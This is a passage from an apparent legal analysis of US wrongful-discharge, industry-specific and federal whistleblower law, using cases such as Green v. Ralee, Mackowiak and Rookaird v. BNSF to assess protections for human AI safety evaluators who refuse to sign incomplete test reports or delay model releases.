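Richard Green's case shows how a company's internal check can become a matter of public policy. Ralee Engineering made fuselage and wing parts for Boeing, Northrop and others, and Green had inspected them since 1968. He said that from 1990 the company shipped parts that had failed his team's inspections. He complained to supervisors, managers and the company president, but never to the government. Ralee changed its practice for Northrop but, by his account, kept sending defective parts to Boeing. Green began photocopying inspection reports as proof. In March 1991 Ralee closed the night shift, citing a fall in orders, and dismissed him along with others. It kept several night-shift inspectors, some less experienced than Green.

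Ralee argued that it could fire Green even if his complaints were the reason, because no statute or constitutional provision prohibited what it was doing. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998), the California Supreme Court ruled 5–2 for Green. Congress had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set safety standards, and FAA rules required aircraft makers such as Boeing to have inspection procedures that also covered their suppliers' parts. Ralee's inspections were therefore part of a public safety scheme, unlike the internal practices in *Turner*.

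Green needed only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that Ralee had broken the FAA's rules, even though those rules placed the main duty on Boeing. But the court decided only that his case could continue. He still had to prove at trial that Ralee had chosen him for dismissal because of his complaints, and the closure of the night shift gave the company another plausible reason.

*Green v. Ralee Engineering* is the most helpful of the older cases for evaluators in San Francisco. California now requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, so an evaluator can argue that the tests in a framework have the same standing as Ralee's inspections. No appellate court is known to have ruled on this argument. A developer could reply that aircraft makers had to submit their inspection procedures for government approval, whereas AI developers write their own frameworks and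 can revise them. The argument is also weaker for tests that appear only in a team's internal procedures. A small developer outside the California statute could still rely on *Turner*.

### A doctor who stopped work on a drug

Dr Grace Pierce, who directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical in New Jersey, objected to a project before anybody had established that it was dangerous. She was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid treatment for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, which some people suspected of causing cancer. The team agreed that it was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. In March 1975, apparently after a directive from the marketing division, everyone on the team except Pierce decided to go ahead with the original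 formula.

Pierce said that continuing would violate her understanding of the Hippocratic oath. Ortho took her off the project, and she resigned after a meeting that left her believing she had been demoted. The courts assumed, for the sake of argument, that Ortho had ended her employment because of the dispute.

In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court recognised a public-policy exception that bars employers from firing someone for refusing an act that would violate "a clear mandate of public policy". The court said such a mandate could come from legislation, regulations, judicial decisions and sometimes a professional code of ethics, a broader list than California's. But it ruled against Pierce, a doctor, because she had called the saccharin in the drug controversial, not harmful, and Ortho could not test the drug on people without approval from the Food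 and Drug Administration (FDA). The court thought "chaos would result" if one doctor's conscience could decide whether research continued. It would have seen the case very differently if the FDA had refused permission and Ortho had insisted on human tests anyway.

Justice Morris Pashman accepted the new rule but thought Pierce should have had a trial. He cited several codes of medical ethics, including the Declaration of Helsinki and the Nuremberg Code, under which doctors should not take part in experiments with unjustified risks. The majority answered that Pierce had not relied on them.

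An evaluator who stops work because a model might be dangerous faces the same problem as Pierce. Experts disagree about AI risks, so the company can describe the refusal as a difference of opinion. Evaluators also don't belong to a licensed profession, so they can't cite anything as authoritative as the medical codes. But the court in Pierce's case was reassured by the FDA's power to stop human trials. No US agency has to approve an AI model before its release, so an evaluator's test may be the last check before the public uses it. That difference should make a judge slower to dismiss a refusal as premature, if the evaluator can identify a law the release would break.

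### A salesman who warned about steel pipe

George Geary had a stronger factual case than Pierce and still lost. He had sold pipe to the oil and gas industry for United States Steel for 14 years. He came to believe that a new high-pressure casing was dangerous and had not been properly tested. His superiors told him to follow directions. He agreed, but kept objecting and took the matter to a vice-president. By his account, the company re-examined the casing, withdrew it from sale and then fired him. The company denied withdrawing it because of him.

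In *Geary v. United States Steel Corp* (1974), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court dismissed Geary's claim by four votes to three. The majority inferred that he had "made a nuisance of himself" by going over his superiors' heads, and that the company had fired him to restore order. It also reasoned that the company was unlikely to be punishing him for his warning about the casing, because it had accepted the warning and withdrawn the product. This is unconvincing, because managers can act on a warning and still resent the person who gave it. Justice Samuel Roberts, dissenting, noted that the company could also have fired Geary for keeping quiet about a defect.

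The majority said that the power to dismiss is especially open to abuse where an employee "must exercise independent, expert judgment in matters of product safety". Geary, a salesman, did not claim to have that role. An AI evaluator plainly could claim it, and would also be reporting on a matter within the job. But the remark did not create a right to sue, and the court's concern for a company's normal chain of command would apply equally to an evaluator who took a complaint straight to the board.

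### Texas, New York, Washington and Montana

The law of the state where an employee works usually governs a claim under these exceptions, so colleagues doing the same tests in different states may have different rights.

Texas has one of the narrowest exceptions. In *Sabine Pilot Service v. Hauck* (1985), a deckhand said his employer had fired him for refusing to pump the boat's bilges into the water, which was illegal. The Texas Supreme Court let him sue, but only because the act carried criminal penalties, and it required him to prove that he was fired solely because he refused. Five years later it declined to extend the exception to an employee who had reported suspected wrongdoing inside his company. An evaluator in Austin who refused to skip a test would need to show that skipping it was a crime, and would lose if the company had also fired them for missing deadlines.

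New York's highest court has refused to recognise a tort claim for wrongful discharge. In *Murphy v. American Home Products* (1983), an assistant treasurer said the company had fired him for exposing improper accounting worth at least $50 million. The court left any change to the at-will rule to the legislature, which has since given employees some statutory protection. In 1992 the court made an exception for a lawyer whose firm had fired him for insisting that it report a colleague's misconduct, as the profession's rules required. In 2012 it declined to make one for a hedge fund's compliance officer who had confronted the chief executive about suspicious trades. The officer had other duties too, and the court did not think compliance was as central to his job as ethical rules are to a lawyer's. A full-time safety evaluator could argue that safety is more central to their job, but would still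 lack a professional code like the lawyer's.

Washington law is more favourable to employees. In *Thompson v. St. Regis Paper Co.* (1984), a financial controller said the company had forced him out for introducing accounting controls that a federal anti-bribery law required. The Washington Supreme Court let him sue, and held that once an employee shows that he or she may have been dismissed for such conduct, the employer must prove another reason. Washington courts also accept earlier judicial decisions as a source of public policy. In 1996 the state's Supreme Court protected an armoured-truck driver who had broken a company safety rule by leaving his truck to save a woman from a man with a knife.

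Montana's good-cause statute has also replaced the judge-made claim. It forbids employers to fire someone for refusing to violate public policy or for reporting a violation. Public policy here means health, safety or welfare policy set by a constitution, statute or administrative rule, so a company's safety framework does not qualify by itself. The statute also covers some material breaches of the employer's own written personnel policies. It generally limits compensation for lost pay and benefits to four years' worth.

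### When a company's promise binds it

An employee who cannot show a breach of public policy may still be able to show a breach of contract. Foley lost his public-policy claim but could pursue a contract claim. He had nearly seven years of good reviews and repeated assurances that his job was safe, and written guidelines set out the grounds for dismissal and seven steps to take before dismissing someone. A jury could find that these amounted to a promise to fire him only for good cause.

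*Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000) set the modern limits in California. John Guz had worked for the engineering company Bechtel for 22 years when it closed his unit and let him go. The California Supreme Court held that long service, raises and good reviews did not by themselves create a right to keep the job, but it left open a claim based on Bechtel's written rules for choosing whom to lay off. It also held that the duty of good faith, which is part of every contract, does not add new restrictions on dismissal.

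Employers try to prevent such claims with disclaimers. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide to California employment law, a handbook statement that employment is at will is not decisive, because courts consider it alongside the company's other policies and conduct. An at-will agreement that the employee has signed is much stronger, and courts have held that an implied understanding cannot override it. Offer letters in the technology industry commonly contain such a term, which would defeat most claims that a safety framework contains a general promise of job security.

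A safety framework is poor evidence of such a promise, because it describes to the public and regulators how the company will treat its models, with little about when it will dismiss staff. A promise not to retaliate against people who report breaches is a better basis for a claim, because it addresses employees directly and rules out one reason for firing them. It is compatible with at-will employment, since the company can still fire them for other reasons. An evaluator could argue that this is an express written promise, which a signed at-will term doesn't contradict. The company would answer that the policy was never part of the contract. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support organisation AIWI, raises this doubt about OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, noting that its protections against retaliation may be voluntary.

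Washington's courts would probably be more receptive. *Thompson* held that "promises of specific treatment in specific situations" can bind an employer if they lead an employee to stay. A pledge not to punish anyone who reports a skipped test is quite specific, while a general commitment to openness is not.

An employer can sometimes end even a binding policy. The California Supreme Court held in 2000 that Pacific Bell could end its job security policy for managers, provided that it had kept the policy for a reasonable time, gave reasonable notice and left benefits already earned intact. An employee who can be fired only for good cause can still be fired for misconduct. Under a 1998 decision of the same court, the employer wins if it honestly concluded after an appropriate investigation that the misconduct occurred, even if a jury would have judged the facts differently.

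One argument against letting courts enforce voluntary safety promises is that a developer that expected a lawsuit over every sentence of its safety framework would write a vaguer one. This argument is weaker for promises not to retaliate, because they do little to protect an employee who cannot enforce them.

### Shares, secrecy, arbitration and visas

Even an employee with a good claim can lose a lot of money by being fired. AI researchers often receive a large part of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. Someone with a $1.2 million grant vesting evenly over four years would forfeit $750,000 if fired after 18 months. A court might later award that loss as damages, but the employee has to live without the money in the meantime and might lose the case. Geary, Tameny, Pierce and Green each waited more than five years after leaving their jobs for the rulings described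 above, and none of their cases had gone to trial by then.

OpenAI once put even employees' vested shares at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting there, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from ever criticising the company. According to AIWI, he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth, which news outlets put at $1.7 million to $2 million. On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the agreements also barred former employees from revealing that the agreements existed. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreements and released former staff from it, unless both sides had promised not to disparage each other. By one estimate, more than 500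 people may have signed the agreements.

Other developers have changed their terms to varying degrees. Anthropic removed similar clauses from its standard severance agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees raising safety concerns. In a January 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating that such agreements cannot prevent safety whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7, while Meta and xAI scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection. OpenAI's policy change does not protect unvested shares, which are usually what an employee loses when fired.

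Confidentiality agreements make it risky to gather evidence. Green photocopied inspection reports, but an evaluator who copied test results today might breach an agreement and give the company a separate reason to dismiss them. In 1995 the US Supreme Court heard the case of an employee who had copied confidential papers to protect herself. Her employer found out only after firing her. The Court held that she could still sue for age discrimination, but that the copying could limit her back pay and rule out reinstatement. Federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or a government official to report a suspected breach of law. As Wilson and colleagues point out, this does not cover disclosing them to the press or the public.

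Many employers also require staff to take disputes to a private arbitrator, which deprives a dismissed employee of a jury, usually of a public hearing, and of most rights of appeal. When an employer insists on arbitrating a public-policy claim, California requires that the arbitrator be neutral and able to award whatever a court could, and that the employer pay the costs particular to arbitration. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), an earlier edition of the guide, cites a case in which a court refused to enforce an arbitration clause because it appeared in a handbook with a disclaimer saying the handbook was not a contract.

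Foreign employees who lose their jobs may have to leave the country. Many skilled workers hold H-1B visas, which depend on the sponsoring employer. After a dismissal, the holder generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status, or leave. Dismissal can also disrupt an application for permanent residence. A former employee can continue a lawsuit from abroad, but few people would refuse an order for that reason alone.

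### Cases A and B in state courts

In California, protection for the evaluator in Case A, who refuses to sign an incomplete test report, depends largely on what the signature would mean. If the report openly lists the tests that the team skipped, signing it deceives nobody, and the refusal resembles Pierce's disagreement with her colleagues. If the signature certifies that the team ran every test, and the company will use the report to tell the public or the state that it followed its framework, the evaluator can argue that signing would help the company break California law. *Tameny* protects the refusal to take part in a crime, and *Green* extends similar protection to safety rules made under a statute. Together, these cases give the evaluator a good chance of reaching a trial. If the report would mislead only the company's own managers, the company could cite *Foley* and argue that the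 matter was private.

The same evaluator would have a harder case in Texas, where the exception only protects employees who refuse an order to commit a crime. An order to falsify a report for a federal agency buying the model might qualify, since knowingly giving the government false information about something important can be a federal crime. In New York, the evaluator would have to rely on a statute. In Washington, a written promise not to retaliate could support a second claim.

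The five evaluators in Case B, who agree to delay the release, neither gain nor lose protection under the public-policy exception by acting together, because each must show that the company fired them for something that public policy protects. They also cannot avoid the NLRB by arguing in state court that the firings violated the NLRA, because federal law generally reserves such disputes for the NLRB.

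As under the NLRA, the evaluators can defend the repeat runs more easily than the days they spent waiting afterwards. If the published framework requires those runs, they can compare themselves to Green, who insisted on inspections that served a public safety scheme. But the company could say it fired them for the waiting, which no law required. A contract claim would probably fail too, because even an employee who can be fired only for good cause can likely be fired for deliberate delay.

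## Nuclear, rail and aviation laws that protect refusing to skip a safety step

Congress has written anti-retaliation laws for several dangerous industries, so workers there don't have to rely on the public-policy exception. The laws for nuclear power, railways and aviation come closest to protecting a work-to-rule, because many disputes under them involve an inspector, conductor or mechanic whose checks delayed work. Unlike Section 7 of the NLRA, these laws protect people who act alone and out of concern for the public.

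Employees who claim retaliation under any of the three laws start by filing a complaint with the Department of Labor. Its Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates, and an administrative law judge at the department can then hold a hearing.

### Section 211 and the nuclear inspectors

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act covers companies licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), their contractors, and many Department of Energy contractors. Under the text in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, these employers may not punish an employee for telling them about an alleged violation of the federal nuclear statutes, or for testifying or helping in a proceeding under those statutes. They also may not punish an employee for refusing to take part in an unlawful practice, "if the employee has identified the alleged illegality to the employer". An inspector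 who refuses to sign something without saying why does not meet this condition.

The original 1978 law protected people who took part in official proceedings or "in any other action to carry out the purposes" of the nuclear statutes, but it did not mention refusals or complaints to an employer. In 1984 two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether "any other action" covered an inspector's everyday work.

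Robert Mackowiak inspected welding at a nuclear plant under construction in Richland, Washington, for University Nuclear Systems, a subcontractor installing the heating and ventilation. When he found faulty work, he had to put a red tag on it and file a report, and work could not resume until the company's engineers had dealt with the problem. In September 1981 he told NRC investigators about quality problems at the company. In October, on the day the investigators discussed the allegations with managers, the company gave him a written warning about his attitude and moved him to another shift.

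In December Mackowiak filed a report about possible falsification of company records. The NRC later found that the company was not complying with NRC rules on this matter. The month after his report, the company had to cut staff. The union contract protected longer-serving employees if their ability and efficiency were substantially equal, but the company dismissed Mackowiak before inspectors with less seniority. It accepted that he was technically competent and justified the dismissal entirely by his attitude.

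In *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems Inc* (1984), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Washington and other western states, held that the law protected inspectors who complained inside the company. Judge Wright explained that NRC regulations required companies to give inspectors enough authority and freedom to identify problems, which made inspectors part of the system of regulation even though a private company paid them. The company objected that it would have to keep "abrasive, insolent, and arrogant" inspectors. Wright replied that it could not fire inspectors "because they do their jobs too well". The company could still fire them for other reasons.

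The court thought that the law probably did not protect Mackowiak's red-tagging of an unattended tool store without authority, but that it arguably did protect his report about the records. It sent the case back to the Department of Labor to decide whether the company would have dismissed him without the protected complaints. The same question would matter to an AI evaluator whose manager calls them "difficult", since the manager might mean that they are rude or just that they keep asking about missing tests.

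Less than six months later, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, took the opposite view in a case about another inspector. Charles Atchison worked for the contractor Brown & Root at the Comanche Peak nuclear plant. He reported defective welds near the ones he had been assigned to inspect, and a later inspection confirmed some of the defects. He also helped map faults in pipe supports until a manager, who thought the number of faults impossibly high, removed him from the team. It later turned out that the manager had ordered the team to use the wrong standard. After Atchison drafted a third report, which questioned the qualifications of another company's inspectors, the manager wrote that "he refuses to limit his scope of responsibility", and Brown & Root fired him.

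The Department of Labor ruled for Atchison but refused to reinstate him because he had lied about his education. The Fifth Circuit threw out that ruling in *Brown & Root v. Donovan* (1984), holding that the law protected only employees who had some contact with a government body. Atchison's lawyer argued that the company fired him for threatening to go to the NRC, but there was no evidence that the managers who fired him knew about the threat.

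Jolly also saw no principled way to limit the reasoning in *Mackowiak* to inspectors. Engineers and architects affect a plant's safety too, so they might claim protection for any technical disagreement with their employer, and eventually every employee could do the same. An AI developer could raise this objection with some force, because much of its technical staff could plausibly describe their work as safety-related. But the Fifth Circuit's own rule oddly protected an inspector who took a defect straight to the government but not one who told a manager first.

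Congress sided with the inspectors in October 1992. According to the Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992), the amendments expressly covered internal complaints and appeared to settle the dispute against the Fifth Circuit. They also added the clause on refusals, extended the filing deadline for complaints from 30 days to 180, and renumbered the provision from Section 210 to Section 211. The change came too late for Macktal, another Brown & Root employee, who had filed his claim in the 1980s. According to the Fifth Circuit, the department finally dismissed it in January 1998 because he had not engaged in protected activity under the old law.

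The 1992 wording partly addresses Jolly's objection. It protects anyone who reports an alleged violation, whatever their job title, but it does not protect every opinion about safety. David Sanders, a maintenance manager at Energy Northwest, objected to the severity level colleagues had given an internal report. The Ninth Circuit rejected his claim because a single difference of opinion of this kind was not protected activity, according to Proskauer's *Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2016). The report concerned access badges, according to the National Law Review's *9th circuit dismisses era whistleblower retaliation claim*, and the company said it had fired Sanders for improperly approving payments to the father of his daughter's child.

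An AI evaluator may well have a similar disagreement with colleagues, such as whether a worrying test result counts as "moderate" or "serious". Under the reasoning in *Sanders*, the evaluator would need to explain which legal requirement the lower rating violates.

The NRC also has its own rule against retaliation, which covers refusals as well as reports (reproduced on FindLaw). A nuclear company that punishes an inspector therefore risks both action by the agency that licenses it and a claim from the inspector.

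### Two kinds of refusal on the railways

The Federal Railroad Safety Act has separate clauses for refusing to break a safety rule and refusing dangerous work. Under the first, a railway may not punish an employee for a lawful, good-faith refusal to violate a federal law or regulation on railway safety, or to help somebody else violate one. This clause is much easier for employees to use because they do not have to show that anyone was in immediate danger.

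The second clause protects employees who refuse to work in hazardous conditions. It also covers employees responsible for inspecting or repairing equipment who refuse to authorise its use. The statute, set out in OSHA's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)*, imposes strict conditions on both:

- The employee acts in good faith and has no reasonable alternative.
- A reasonable person would think there was an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and too little time to remove it without the refusal.
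- Where possible, the employee has told the railway about the hazard and said that they will not continue unless it is fixed.

A railway employee who reports a hazardous condition need only act in good faith to be protected. When there is time to send a report, reporting is therefore legally safer than stopping work, unless a specific federal rule forbids what the employer wants.

### The brake test that BNSF thought unnecessary

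Curtis Rookaird relied on the clause about breaking safety rules after the freight railway BNSF fired him in 2010. His case is the closest one described here to an individual work-to-rule, because his managers believed a safety check was part of a deliberate delay.

On 23 February 2010, Rookaird led a three-person crew in Washington state. The crew had to move 42 railcars onto storage tracks before serving customers elsewhere. They first tested the air brakes, which took between 20 and 45 minutes. During the test, a supervisor said over the radio, "from where I'm from, we don't have to air test the cars." The crew replied that they would finish the test, and they did.

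Five hours into the shift, the crew had not moved all the cars or reached any customers, so the supervisor sent for another crew to take over. BNSF had recently moved its crews to a different depot, which reduced their overtime, and a second supervisor thought Rookaird was slowing the work in revenge. Back at the depot, Rookaird completed his timesheet at 8:02 p.m. but recorded his finishing time as 8:30 and left the sheet unsigned. He was told to go home but stayed and argued with a colleague.

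BNSF fired him for inefficient work, dishonesty about his hours, failing to sign the timesheet and disobeying the instruction to leave. In *BNSF wins reversal of adverse $1.3 million judgment* (2018), the railway's law firm, Jones Day, described one reason as taking part in a "work slowdown".

The trial judge ruled that federal law had not required the brake test, but said the question was close and let the jury decide whether Rookaird had reasonably believed that it did. In 2016 the jury found for him, and the court awarded more than $1.2 million. BNSF appealed, arguing that Rookaird had not refused anything because nobody had ordered him to stop the test, and that skipping an unnecessary test would not have broken any rule.

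The Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments in *Rookaird v. BNSF Railway* (2018). Judge Tunheim, writing for the majority, held that a supervisor's remarks can amount to an implied order, and that an employee can refuse such an order by carrying on. He also held that a good-faith belief that the order was illegal was enough, even if the employee turned out to be wrong. Otherwise, a railway could fire someone for refusing an order that everyone at the time thought was illegal, then escape liability because of a technicality discovered later.

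But Tunheim added that an employee who merely performs basic job duties has not refused to break a rule unless a rule covers those duties. Doing a safety job carefully is therefore not automatically a protected refusal. The employer must in some way press the employee to stop or skip a step, and the employee must reasonably believe that a federal rule requires that step.

One judge dissented on the question of good faith. The statute protects people who report what they "reasonably" believe is a violation, but its clause on refusals does not contain those words. The dissenting judge thought Congress might have left them out deliberately, because a mistaken refusal, unlike a mistaken report, can hold up a railway. In 2013 another appeals court had read a law for truck drivers in a similar way, protecting a refusal to drive only if there was an actual violation. The majority said that law was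 different because its relevant clause says nothing about good faith. A conductor who makes an honest and reasonable mistake can therefore be protected where a truck driver would not be.

Rookaird still lost the award. The trial judge had told the jury to treat the brake test as one of the reasons for the dismissal, although BNSF's managers had testified that the test played no part. The Ninth Circuit held that the jury should have decided this question.

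### What the courts made of Rookaird's slow work

Rookaird died before the second trial, and his estate continued the case. In 2022 the judge, sitting without a jury, found that the test had contributed to the dismissal. BNSF had fired Rookaird partly for inefficiency, and it conceded that the test had caused some of the delay. But the judge found that BNSF would have fired him even without the test, because its disciplinary policy allowed dismissal for a single act of gross dishonesty or insubordination.

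A divided panel of three appeals judges set that decision aside in 2024, but a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit restored it in May 2025. Judge Graber (2025), who wrote the opinion, noted that the test took up only about a tenth of the time BNSF considered inefficient, and that BNSF's policy did not allow dismissal for inefficiency alone. The other two crew members had taken part in the same test and slow work, but they had signed out properly and gone home, and BNSF punished them less severely. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025, as Hoff (2025) reported in *High Court Skips Ex-BNSF Conductor's Retaliation Suit*.

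An employer therefore cannot make a protected check irrelevant to a case by calling it inefficiency. If it fires someone for being slow, and the check caused part of the delay, the check contributed to the dismissal. The law does not protect the rest of the delay, which in Case B would be the days the evaluators spent waiting.

No one directly ordered Rookaird to stop the test. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit allowed the jury to treat the supervisor's remarks as an implied order to stop. But in 2022 the trial judge counted the lack of an actual order against Rookaird, reasoning that it showed the test had mattered little to BNSF. A written instruction to skip the test would have strengthened Rookaird's case on both points.

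### Aviation workers who report defects

The Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century, usually called AIR21, protects employees who give their employer or the federal government information about a violation of air safety rules. The current text, which OSHA reproduces under the same title, covers aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers as well as airlines. Richard Green, who had to rely on California's public-policy exception after reporting defective aircraft parts, could probably bring a claim under AIR21 today.

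AIR21 does not mention refusals to work. The Teamsters' *Whistleblower Protection for Employees in the Aviation Industry* explains that the Secretary of Labor still reads it as protecting some employees who refuse to work because they reasonably believe conditions are unsafe. This protection is less secure than the railway law's express clause because it depends on how officials and courts interpret the statute.

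Aviation workers often don't need to refuse anything to be protected, because recording a defect is part of their job and also gives the employer safety information. *AIR21 Policies*, a Department of Labor digest, quotes an administrative law judge on the resulting conflict between pilots, who must record irregularities, and their managers, who want flights to leave on time.

In August 2007 AirTran Airways took a pilot off flying duty because of a sudden spike in his reports of mechanical faults. It held a 17-minute hearing and fired him a week later, saying he had not satisfactorily explained the increase. OSHA concluded that his answers were appropriate and that the airline had retaliated against him. In January 2012, more than four years after the dismissal, OSHA ordered AirTran to reinstate him and pay more than $1 million, according to the Department of Labor. The order was preliminary,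 and either side could appeal it.

On 2 July 2014, a Southwest Airlines mechanic found two cracks in a Boeing 737 during a check that included walking around the aircraft and looking at its fuselage. Southwest took the aircraft out of service. Three days later, managers questioned him about working beyond his assignment and gave him a letter warning that he could be disciplined if he did it again. *Whistleblower Lawsuit Southwest Airlines*, a law firm's account, reports that Southwest argued the letter was not a punishment and had nothing to do with his reporting a safety problem.

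An administrative law judge ruled for the mechanic in January 2015. Southwest then settled, agreeing to remove the letter from his file and pay $35,000 in legal fees, according to DOM Magazine's *A disturbing trend*. His managers' complaint was much like the one against Atchison at Comanche Peak, who had also found a real defect in something nearby. An AI evaluator assigned to test a model's chemistry knowledge could face the same accusation after noticing that the model can also help with cyberattacks.

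### Defect reports during contract talks

AIR21 protects a mechanic who reports a defect, but when many mechanics coordinate their reports, those reports may also be part of an unlawful slowdown. Airlines and unions have argued over this when reports have risen during contract talks, because under the Railway Labor Act a court can order a union to stop a slowdown. Courts did so at US Airways and American Airlines.

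NBC New York reported that two whistleblower complaints accused Southwest supervisors of pressing mechanics not to document problems. In one case, managers questioned a mechanic who had found corrosion in a rudder, and the same problem then turned up on several other Southwest aircraft, according to NBC DFW. In February 2019, after years of contract talks, Southwest sued the mechanics' union, alleging that its members were grounding aircraft with minor defect reports to gain leverage. The union denied this. The two sides reached a tentative contract agreement the following month.

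Suppose that a mechanic has received messages urging colleagues to ground as many aircraft as possible before the next bargaining session. The mechanic then finds corrosion on an aircraft and writes it up as the maintenance manual requires. A court could order the union to stop the campaign, and the report would be evidence of that campaign. But if the airline fired the mechanic, the report might still qualify for protection under AIR21, which has no exception for contract talks and does not expressly require a pure motive.

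The airline would reply that it fired the second mechanic for joining a slowdown and would have done so regardless of the report. Messages between mechanics would help prove this, as would evidence that the mechanic had ignored similar corrosion until the talks began. The mechanic's claim would be weaker still if the rules allowed the airline to repair the fault later and the report did not point to any violation.

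A change in one person's reports is also much weaker evidence of coordination than a change across a group, like the one at US Airways. AirTran had only one pilot's reports, and that pilot might have flown older aircraft or become more careful.

### What AI evaluators have and lack

The three statutes differ in the time employees have to complain and in what they can recover:

| | Nuclear (Section 211) | Rail (Federal Railroad Safety Act) | Aviation (AIR21) |
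|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complain | 180 days | 180 days | 90 days |
| Right to start again in federal court if the department is slow | After one year | After 210 days, with a jury if either side wants one | None in the statute |
| Main remedies | Reinstatement, back pay, compensation and legal costs | The same, plus up to $250,000 in punitive damages | Reinstatement, back pay, compensation and legal costs |

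Employees also cannot waive their rights under the railway law through any agreement or condition of employment. The nuclear and aviation laws do not protect employees who deliberately cause a violation without their employer's instruction, so an inspector who deliberately falsifies a record without such an instruction cannot gain protection by reporting it afterwards.

All three laws depend on binding safety rules that the employer did not write alone. When Rookaird and BNSF disagreed about whether a brake test was necessary, a judge could settle the question by reading federal regulations. If an AI evaluator and a manager disagree about whether to repeat a test, they may have only the company's own safety framework to consult. California law makes some of that framework binding but does not set a detailed public standard for each test.

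Each industry also has a regulator that inspects companies and can confirm that an employee was right. The NRC confirmed Mackowiak's report about falsified records, which made it harder for his employer to blame the report on a bad attitude. AI evaluators have no comparable agency to confirm their warnings, so a warning may remain an unresolved disagreement between experts.

AI evaluators can more easily show good faith and a reasonable belief, because they have technical training and their test records may show exactly why they are worried. But these laws usually require a belief that the company is breaking a safety rule or, for a railway worker who refuses hazardous work, that somebody is in imminent danger. A reasonable belief that a model might cause a catastrophe next year would not meet either condition.

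The statutes do not cover AI developers as such. OSHA's list of employers covered by the nuclear law, for example, consists of the NRC, the Department of Energy, and companies that hold or seek nuclear licences or work as contractors. A developer with a Department of Energy contract might be covered, but an evaluator there would still have to complain about a violation of the nuclear statutes, not just a general fear about the model.

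### Case A in a nuclear plant, on a railway and at an airline

The evaluator in Case A, who refuses an order to sign an incomplete test report, has no claim under any of these laws if the employer is an ordinary AI developer in San Francisco. An inspector who refused a similar order in the nuclear, rail or aviation industry could have a good claim.

At a nuclear plant, the inspector would need to tell the employer why signing was illegal. Saying only "I won't sign this" would not satisfy the clause on refusals, but "the NRC's rules require the three inspections we skipped" probably would. That second statement could also count as telling the employer about an alleged violation, which Section 211 protects separately. If the rules left the number of inspections to professional judgement, the company would compare the inspector to Sanders and call the dispute a difference of opinion.

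A railway inspector would have the strongest claim. The order to sign is explicit, so it would be clear that the inspector had refused it. The inspector would need to believe, reasonably and in good faith, that signing would break a federal safety rule, though under *Rookaird* that belief could be mistaken. The separate clause on refusing to authorise the use of equipment seems written for this situation, but it would help only if the equipment posed an imminent danger and there was no time to deal with the danger in another way.

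AIR21 clearly protects giving information about a violation but less clearly protects a refusal, so an aircraft mechanic would do best to put the objection in writing. Federal aviation rules prohibit false maintenance records, so a mechanic who told a manager that the record listed work nobody had done would be reporting a violation. If the record stated which tests were missing, signing it might not break any rule, and the mechanic would need to show that the aircraft could not lawfully fly without those tests.

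## General federal whistleblower law and the bills written for AI workers

No federal whistleblower law specifically covers AI developers, so an evaluator has to fit a safety concern into laws about investors, employees' own safety at work, or government money. They protect reports much more readily than refusals, and none protects employees for agreeing to delay a release.

| Law | What employees may report | To whom | Refusals | Time to act |
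|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Fraud against shareholders, mail, wire or bank fraud, breaches of securities rules | A manager or internal investigator, a federal agency, Congress | Not mentioned | 180 days |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Breaches of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Not mentioned | Usually six years |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Dangers to employees at work | The employer or OSHA | Only in imminent danger | 30 days |
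| False Claims Act | Fraud on the federal government | Nobody in particular | Sometimes | Three years |
| Federal contractor law | Breaches of law relating to a contract, specific dangers to the public | Company investigators, contract officials, inspectors general, Congress | Not mentioned | Three years |

### How a skipped test can become securities fraud

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting fraud at Enron. It bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe is one of the kinds of fraud in the table. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, notes that the Act may protect staff at listed companies with AI products.

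Lying about a skipped safety test can break securities law, even though skipping the test does not in itself. Suppose a listed developer announces that it ran every test in its safety framework, but an evaluator knows that the team left out three. The company may have committed securities fraud if the people behind the announcement knew it was false, or were reckless about whether it was true, and if a reasonable investor would have considered the missing tests important. An evaluator who tells a manager about this does not have to prove fraud and needs only a reasonable belief that it occurred.

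The announcement's wording matters because courts usually consider a statement such as "we take safety seriously" too vague to mislead investors. A claim that the company ran every required test is specific enough for anyone with the test records to check. Wilson and colleagues point out that this approach is weak when a company has made no public safety commitments, because it could then develop a dangerous model without deceiving its investors about them.

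Employees who report falsified test data may be protected even if shareholders are not the victims. Two employees of Parexel, a company that runs drug trials, said that colleagues had recorded false times for tests on trial participants. In 2011 the Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board let their case continue, holding that a report of mail or wire fraud can be protected even if it does not allege fraud against shareholders. Some federal courts have read the law more narrowly.

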